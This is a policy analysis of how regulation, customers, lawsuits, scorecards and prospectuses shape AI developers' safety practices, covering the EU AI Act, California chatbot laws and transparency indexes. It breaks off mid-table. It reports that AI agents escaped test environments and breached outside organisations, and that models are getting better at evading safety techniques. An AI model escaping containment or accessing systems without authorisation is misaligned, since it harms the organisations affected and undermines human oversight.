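In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California demanded answers or opened investigations.

In mid-January, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people on its platform to put them in revealing clothing. It said it would also block users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only where this was illegal.

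The second restriction is a very clear case of regional compliance. The company used the same model in both countries but allowed requests in one that it blocked in the other. The filter was easy to limit by region and the feature was popular, so the formula would predict this result.

The first restriction applied worldwide, even though laws differ between countries. Bad publicity probably mattered, since an American victim can embarrass a company as much as a European one. But journalists soon found that Grok's separate app could still make such images. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

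### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act's first major enforcement cases may concern how developers test models in their own laboratories, which is much harder to split by region. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. More than 30 providers received requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

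OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office considered these insufficient. The office's security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

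*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU.

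The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests when their agents escaped, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI never placed that model on the EU market, it can argue that the Act's duties never began.

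There are several replies to this argument:

- **Internal use can count.** Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates testing a model from putting it to work inside the company. He argues that the Act plausibly covers the second unless the company built and used the model solely for scientific research. The Commission's guidance also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a product that the company sells.
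- **Duties can start before release.** Under the Code, which both companies signed, a provider must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The reply works best for a model that the company sells or intends to sell.
- **Real-world testing is not exempt.** The exclusion for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. However, the Act has in mind a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave.

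The second reply seems the most promising for the Commission. It fits the view of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could be a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though it may still not cover a pure research model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, whereas California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

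SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, which the AI Act addresses less clearly. The AI Act's uncertainty matters because developers use their strongest models internally for AI research, sometimes long before release. If the Act's exemption covers that work, a company could reduce its European exposure by keeping a dangerous model in-house for longer, where outsiders know least about it.

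If the Commission wins, the effect could spread well beyond Europe. OpenAI tests a model before selling it anywhere, so it cannot easily run a secure test environment for the EU and a poorly secured one for everyone else. It would have to change how it works in San Francisco to satisfy the Commission.

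## Business customers and consumers: what each demands of a developer

A developer that sells one model worldwide can still treat its customers differently. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that businesses and programmers sent through its API unless they opted in. In late April, during its dispute with Italy's Garante, it added a setting that let ordinary ChatGPT users opt out of having their conversations used for training.

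Business buyers can negotiate better terms before they sign, while most people who download a chatbot accept the developer's terms without reading them. Pressure on consumers' behalf usually comes from courts, legislators, regulators and the press after someone has been hurt.

### What a business asks for before it signs

A bank that wants to use an AI model in customer service will usually send the developer a security questionnaire early on. If the answers are poor, the bank may rule the developer out before anyone has tried the model. Otherwise, its lawyers negotiate the remaining terms.

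| Request | What the developer supplies | What the buyer wants to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificates | A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate | Its data |
| Data terms | Limits on storage, access and training | Trade secrets and its customers' privacy |
| Audit rights | Permission to inspect, or an outside auditor's report instead | Its standing with its own regulator |
| Documentation | Model cards, test results and known limits | The product it builds on the model |
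| Indemnity | A promise to cover certain legal claims | Its money |

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. In the more demanding version, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The newer ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management, and Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing AI risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

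Regulated customers pass some of their own regulatory exposure on to suppliers through the terms they demand. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. An American AI developer that wants their business for such functions has to accept these terms, even if no financial regulator has ever contacted it.

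Some protections go only to business customers. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers against copyright claims over its models' output and to pay the resulting costs. The promise did not cover users of the free chatbot.

Much of the paperwork is also seen only by the two companies. Suppliers normally show a SOC 2 report, for example, only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. A developer could therefore satisfy demanding buyers and still look secretive to outsiders, as a Chinese company does if it reports only to its regulator.

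### Do business-focused developers disclose more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

The researchers classified the companies as business-focused if they had their own API but no mobile app on Google's app store, consumer-focused if they had only an app, and mixed if they had both.

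| Company | Customers | Score | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Business | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | Business | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Business | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Mixed | 46 | No |
| Google | Mixed | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | Business | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mixed | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Mixed | 32 | No |
| Meta | Consumer | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Mixed | 26 | No |
| Mistral | Mixed | 18 | No |
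| Midjourney | Consumer | 14 | No |
| xAI | Mixed | 14 | No |

The four business-focused companies average 68, and the other nine average about 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data, the risk tests and the available safeguards. An ordinary user can do much less with that information.

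The business group has only four companies, though, and its average falls sharply, to 59, without IBM. Amazon, the largest seller in the group, scores below Anthropic and Google, which both have consumer apps. The test for sorting companies is also crude, since it counts Anthropic as mixed although most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Moving Anthropic into the business group would lower the group's average to about 64.

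How the researchers collected the information could also explain part of the gap. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which let them reveal facts that outsiders could not have found. The researchers had to write the reports for six other companies, which scored only 25 on average. But even among the seven companies that wrote their own, the four business-focused ones average 68, against about 36 for Google, OpenAI and Meta.

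Business customers do not always get this much openness. In the index's first edition, in 2023, AI21 Labs scored 25 and Amazon 12, well below the average of 37. Both already sold models to businesses, which suggests that having business customers is not enough to make a developer open. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI came first and second that year. Scores from later editions are not strictly comparable, because the researchers have since changed most of the indicators and the way they collect information.

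Selection is another problem with the business average of 68, which is too high if the companies that declined to take part are secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, declined, as did Microsoft and Nvidia. One unnamed company that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

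### What sets the top three apart

Writer and AI21 Labs are small, little-known companies that have to persuade cautious buyers to choose them over Google or OpenAI, and openness is one way to do it. IBM is large and famous, so small size cannot explain its score, but it too has to win customers from developers with more capable models. It advertises its models with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust."

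The top three may also risk less by disclosing. IBM put the total cost of a Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put its costs at $7–8 million. A frontier competitor would probably learn little from the details of such small projects. Google, by contrast, refused to say how much computing power it had used, arguing that the number could help rivals work out its methods.

Amazon's result fits this explanation better than one based on customers. Like IBM, Amazon sells to businesses, but it is also a technology giant that competes with Google. It received the same mark as Google on 82 of the 100 indicators, more than it shared with any other company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the research team, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

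### Openness about data, openness about danger

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point by publishing a poor test result. The results by topic also show that the business-focused companies' lead is mostly about how they built their models:

| Share of indicators met | IBM | Writer | AI21 Labs | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
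| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 58% | 92% | 17% | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| Computing power | 100% | 100% | 22% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Risks | 100% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about computing power, but they disclosed as much about risks as AI21 Labs and more than Writer and Amazon. They disclosed as much about safeguards as IBM. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time.

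Even IBM's perfect score for risks is weak evidence about catastrophic harm. IBM reported results for seven kinds of harm, including explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information. These tests make sense for a company worried about embarrassing or illegal output, but they would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. IBM had less reason to test for that because its model was much smaller than the frontier models.

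### Certificates before safety tests

The difference between data security and model safety is clearer with AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications, 5 that control a browser or device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It records public information on 45 topics for each agent, and the companies had four weeks to correct the entries.

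Half of the agents' developers cited a safety framework, and the researchers found none for 10 of the 30 agents. Security and compliance standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were more common, and only 5 agents had none documented. But 25 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

Business agents had the largest gaps in safety information. The researchers could not find 66% of the safety and evaluation information they looked for, compared with 44% for chat agents. They explain that business platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, holds compliance certificates and hired a security firm to try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

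The comparison is a little unfair to business platforms. The researchers counted only information about the agent itself, but most of these platforms run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish their own safety tests. A platform might reasonably rely on the model developer's tests for biological risks. But those tests don't show what happens when a customer gives the agent access to its sales records and lets it act without approval. Seven of the 13 business platforms offered customers optional guardrails but documented no way of containing the agent.

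How much is disclosed about an agent's safety seems to depend more on its developer than on its customers. Only four products had a system card for the agent as well as the underlying model, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool for programmers, was the only agent with public information on all eight safety topics.

Together, the two indexes suggest that business customers get good information about the risks they would have to pay for, such as a data leak or a copyright claim. Neither gives much reason to think these customers ask about more serious risks.

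### How harm to consumers becomes a safety measure

Consumer chatbots had some protections before any prominent lawsuit. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, and the chatbot could direct people in distress to a crisis line. But a child could easily lie about their age, and parents had no controls. Stronger measures came after families sued.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Two Texas families sued the company in December. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. The judge declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech and let Garcia pursue claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The ruling made similar suits against other developers look more promising.

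Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that those safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

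Regulators and legislators soon followed:

- **11 September 2025:** The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. This was a study, not an accusation of lawbreaking.
- **13 October 2025:** Governor Newsom approved California's first companion-chatbot law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.
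- **November 2025:** Seven more suits accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides and delusions.
- **January 2026:** Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.
- **June 2026:** Florida sued OpenAI.
- **10 September 2026:** Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.
- **13–14 October 2026:** Eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI.

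State senators introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Raine's death. His case and a report about Meta brought the bill more attention, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Reuters revealed in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it, and two weeks later announced interim limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers.

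### Which measures came before the law

| Date | Measure | Earlier pressure | Did a chatbot law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers, then activity reports for parents in March | Suits by Garcia and the Texas families | No |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | *Raine v. OpenAI* | No |
| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters | The Reuters report and the federal inquiry | No |
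| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several suits and the federal inquiry | No |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating ChatGPT users' ages | Several suits and the federal inquiry | No |
| January 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters | The federal inquiry, and suits over its social networks | No |

ChatGPT had been available for almost three years before OpenAI introduced parental controls, 34 days after the Raines sued. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detected signs of serious distress. The company may already have been working on some of the controls, but the suit probably made them more urgent.

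Character.AI's reasons for ending open-ended chats are harder to identify. By late October 2025 it faced several suits and the federal inquiry, and the day before its announcement two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Newsom had just vetoed a California bill that would have severely restricted children's access to such chatbots, so the company's rule was stricter than what its home state was willing to impose.

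SB 243's requirements are modest. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis lines. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

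The word "knows" gave companies a reason not to check users' ages, because those that checked had more duties. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). From July 2027, operators that admit children must also assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. Persistent memory and push notifications must be off by default.

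Parental controls will also become compulsory, nearly two years after OpenAI introduced them. OpenAI supported the bill, which had broad support according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Like the tougher version of SB 53 that OpenAI called for, the law would make competitors do what OpenAI was already doing.

The companies also helped shape the bill. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic avoided having to comply because it does not allow users under 18. According to Eichen and Leong, however, a company that excludes minors escapes most of the duties but must still check ages and publish how it does so.

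In other states, Google and other tech companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

### The limits of pressure through lawsuits

Lawsuits can address harms that the frontier safety laws leave out. For example, bad medical advice falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

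However, someone has to be hurt first, and the victim or their family must connect the harm to a particular company. The resulting measures also tend to address the kind of harm that prompted them. OpenAI added parental controls after a teenager's death, but these would not help an adult with delusions.

The risk of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a model's risks may make it easier for injured customers to sue the company. If an internal test shows that a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations, a plaintiff can use the result to argue that the company knew. A business buyer, by contrast, might reward the company for sharing the same result before they sign a contract. This difference could help explain why consumer-focused companies publish less, although the Transparency Index includes only two of them.

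Safety promises also carry legal risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

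### Who pays to prevent a catastrophe?

If a criminal used an AI model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no contract with the model's developer. A customer who pays more for a safer model is therefore mainly protecting strangers, who benefit whether or not they contribute.

Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a €1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. It prevents an expected €100 million of damage a year, so it is well worth having. But if the developer's business customers would suffer only 2% of the damage, the safeguard is worth €2 million to them, and they would not pay for it even if they negotiated together. In practice, each would negotiate alone and could hope that the others would pay.

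Consumers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A parent may choose a chatbot because it has good parental controls, but hardly anyone will pay an extra €5 a month to make an epidemic slightly less likely. Lawsuits are little help either. A very large disaster could bankrupt the developer before it had compensated everyone, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

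Customers pay for some of this protection without intending to. A bank wants its data to be safe from hackers, and some of the access controls that protect the data also make a model's weights harder to steal. Businesses want agents that follow instructions and stay within their permissions, since an agent that deletes a database costs the customer money. Better control of agents should also reduce the risk of larger accidents. A bank gets no such everyday benefit from tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

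Government customers may be an exception, because a state suffers much of the harm from an attack on its population. A defence ministry or health service could require tests for dangerous capabilities as a condition of a contract. But it might care more about getting the most capable model, and the condition would only influence a developer that wanted the contract.

States have also begun to apply consumer protection law to agents that get out of control. The eight states cite the Hugging Face attack in their complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa wins on that count, OpenAI will be penalised under a consumer protection law for a danger that few of its customers had asked about.

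## Outside scrutiny: scorecards, watchdogs, the press and stock-market disclosure

Breaking a safety promise can harm a developer even if no safety law or customer contract covers it. If someone checks the promise and publishes how the company fell short, the company may lose reputation, staff, customers or share value.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not hold them to the promise. No regulator had ordered the change, but OpenAI competes for researchers who can easily find work elsewhere.

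Losses like these are not part of regulatory exposure, because they do not come from the law, but the arithmetic is similar:

**Expected cost of a gap = chance that someone finds it × chance that they can publicise it × loss if they do**

Suppose two identical companies would each lose €20 million if the public learned that they had skipped a promised test. The first is in a country with public safety documents, local watchdogs and a free press. If there is a 50% chance that someone outside the company discovers the skipped test, and an 80% chance that the discovery then becomes public, the company's expected loss is €8 million. The second reports only to a regulator, in a country where journalists avoid embarrassing important companies. If its chances are 10% and 20%, its expected loss is €400,000.

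Public documents make gaps easier to find. For instance, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's published framework and safety report. Local watchdogs know the country's language and law, and they can talk to employees and speak at hearings.

### Lessons from environmental reports

Research on pollution has tested these ideas. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) describes work on selective disclosure, in which a company publishes many figures about its minor harms and omits the major ones. The full article on this research, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

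The researchers used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates how much environmental damage companies do. They scored each company as follows:

**Selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators represent**

In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81%, and so looks very open. But those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, so its score is the difference, 0.30. A company that published only its worst impacts would have a negative score.

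Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. They have more to hide, but they also attract more attention and are more likely to get caught. In the draft, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure.

The most damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively if their home country had many environmental groups per person or strong civil liberties. Neither factor made a measurable difference for companies in general. Companies from countries with closer ties to the rest of the world disclosed less selectively, although this result disappeared in one of the researchers' alternative calculations.

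A foreign stock-market listing was more clearly associated with openness. Companies with one had an average score of −0.106, against −0.051 for the others. The negative averages mean that both groups tended to publish their more harmful impacts, but companies with a foreign listing did so more. This does not prove that the listing caused the difference, because companies that were already open may have been more willing to list abroad. The study also provides little evidence about journalists, since it used press freedom only as a control variable.

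The measure is hard to apply to AI. Trucost could assign a cost of $31 to a tonne of greenhouse gas, but nobody has an agreed price for a slightly higher chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. For example, a developer might publish results for 9 of 12 risk areas and omit biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its score would be 0.55 if those three areas account for 80% of the expected harm, but if they account for 30%, its score would be 0.05 and it would hardly seem selective.

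AI scorecards have not solved this problem. The Transparency Index gives every indicator equal weight, so a developer gets as much credit for disclosing a fact about its data as for disclosing one about its models' most dangerous abilities.

### How AI companies respond to scorecards

Developers responded to the Transparency Index at first. Wan and colleagues report that in the second edition, in 2024, every company that had also appeared in the first edition disclosed something new, with new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of the rise came from asking companies to write reports, instead of relying on what was already public.

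After that improvement, the average fell to about 41 in 2025. The two editions are not strictly comparable, but some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Five of the companies in the 2025 edition (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. All five scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

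This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek is not a member and scored 32, within the same range. Microsoft is a member but declined to take part. Meta's score also fell by 29 points in a year, to about half its previous level, which would be surprising if the company were trying to avoid a bad result.

Companies' responses to the AI Safety Index survey show a similar mixture of cooperation and indifference. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 xAI failed to answer for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five also answered for the previous edition, so at least one other company must have started answering.

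xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions, and its grade dropped from a D to an F. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its grade, while four received lower ones. The Institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so the grades are not perfectly comparable, but there is little sign that a bad grade makes most companies improve within seven months.

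### Late and missing safety documents

Watchdogs and journalists have often criticised developers for late or missing documents, with varied results:

| Company | Criticism | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card | Published a short card about three weeks later and fuller test results after that |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | Refused to write one, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
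| xAI | Missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework | Published the framework in August |
| xAI | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card | Published a card in August |
| DeepSeek | Reviewers at the journal *Nature* asked for more information on its R1 model, including its safety | Added it to the article, which appeared in September 2025 |
| Z.ai and Mistral | Promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024 | Had not published one by June 2026 |

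Even the corrections may not all have been responses to criticism. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that a model card would follow. xAI published its two documents less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and shortly after it signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Regulation could explain their release at least as well as complaints from researchers and the Midas Project could.

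The DeepSeek case is easier to interpret because *Nature*'s reviewers could recommend against publication, and DeepSeek wanted the prestige of an article there. A foreign journal therefore got safety information from a Chinese company without help from Chinese journalists or watchdogs, but only eight months after DeepSeek released the model.

OpenAI responded to criticism over GPT-4.1 by disputing whether the promise applied, which is one way a company can escape such criticism. A month later, it opened a web page with safety test results for its models, which gave outsiders some of what they had asked for.

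Some companies can simply endure bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, the same kind of restriction that OpenAI dropped within days in 2024.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, which gives outsiders a new document to check. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

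Mills and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describe warnings that go well beyond the usual ones about competition and debt:

| Subject | What Anthropic tells investors |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Measuring safety | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to tell how well aligned they are |
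| Internal use | Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work |
| Competition | Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures |
| Incidents | Four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident |

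Anthropic also describes one of its safety policies as a business risk. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that, however the case ends, the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

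Investors can use this information to press for fewer restrictions as well as for more safety, but they would have limited power to force either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

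### Why a prospectus carries more weight than a blog post

Anthropic had warned about catastrophic AI for years, and those warnings helped its image as the safety-conscious developer. The State of AI points out that the risk section of a prospectus differs from such warnings because it is a legal representation for which the company can be liable.

US law is unusually strict about prospectuses. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated carefully. Investors can also sue over a false statement in a listed company's blog post, but they usually have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

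If a company made a false statement when raising $10 billion and its shares then fell by 20%, buyers who still held the shares could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall.

This liability encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders who were warned have a weaker case. A long list of risks is therefore poor evidence of how likely management thinks each one is. Reports of specific events are more informative. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so Anthropic had a strong reason to report the four models' break-ins.

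Mills calls Anthropic's S-1 unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because a company can list an extraordinary danger and still give it little space among 90 pages of other risks.

A prospectus is also written for investors. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so harm to others matters in a prospectus mainly if it could cost the company money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

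### Chinese developers in Hong Kong

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its competitor MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Under Hong Kong law, untrue statements in a prospectus can be a crime, and directors may have to compensate investors for them.

Zhipu's and MiniMax's listing documents cover more conventional legal risks than Anthropic's existential ones. Zhipu had to disclose to investors that it is on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. MiniMax reported a copyright suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. It earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China, so foreign law matters greatly to its shareholders. Both documents also cover China's rules on generative AI.

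So far, these companies show little sign of the greater openness one might expect from the study by Marquis and colleagues, which treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Safety Index survey in 2026, but it had also answered before it listed. Five months after listing, it still had not published a safety framework, and its grade had fallen from a D to a D-.

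### Does scrutiny punish openness?

Companies that publish more give their critics more to use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in response to the Institute's survey, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The Institute recorded this as "No policy" and urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Mistral didn't answer the survey, and its entry reads "No information found".

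This could discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer thinks a safety test has a 30% chance of going badly. Publishing a bad result would cost it €5 million in lost business, while publishing a good one would bring in €1 million. If it has to promise in advance to publish, it can expect to lose €800,000, so it would do better to keep the result secret or not run the test.

Developers have more reason to disclose results if silence also hurts them. Scorecards lower a company's grade for silence. OpenAI earned a B- for information sharing despite its admission, while Mistral earned a D-. If readers assumed the worst about every silent company, developers with decent results would publish them to stand out, and eventually only those with the worst results would stay silent. But silence can have other explanations, such as confidential reports to a regulator. Journalists can also attack a published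 failure much more easily than a missing test.

The environmental study is only partly reassuring. Heavy polluters, which faced more scrutiny, disclosed less selectively, but a company that disclosed nothing scored zero for selectivity, the same as one that disclosed everything. Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they left out the silent companies. Scrutiny therefore seems to go with more honest reports among companies that publish something, but it could also have led others to publish nothing.

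A rule that makes every developer publish the same test results would remove much of the penalty for openness. It would not protect a company that volunteers more, such as an account of a near miss. Developers can share such information privately instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not name the companies involved or describe any incidents. Competitors may learn from these exchanges, but journalists and watchdogs cannot check them.

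## How expected regulation brings safety measures forward

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California required large developers to have one. Fear of bad publicity or concern about the risks can lead a company to act this early. Expected regulation can too, because a likely law already adds to a developer's exposure.

### Three motives for acting early

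A company that expects a safety law may want to prevent it, shape it or be ready for it.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure behind industry self-regulation. Companies may be able to prevent a law by persuading legislators that their industry can police itself and doesn't need one.

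A company that wants to shape a law develops a practice that legislators can copy. If they do, the company already complies and its competitors have to catch up. A company that only wants to be ready hires staff, writes procedures and tests its systems before the deadline to avoid a last-minute rush.

The three motives should lead to different behaviour:

| Motive | When the company acts | How visible the measure is | How the company lobbies |
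|---|---|---|---|
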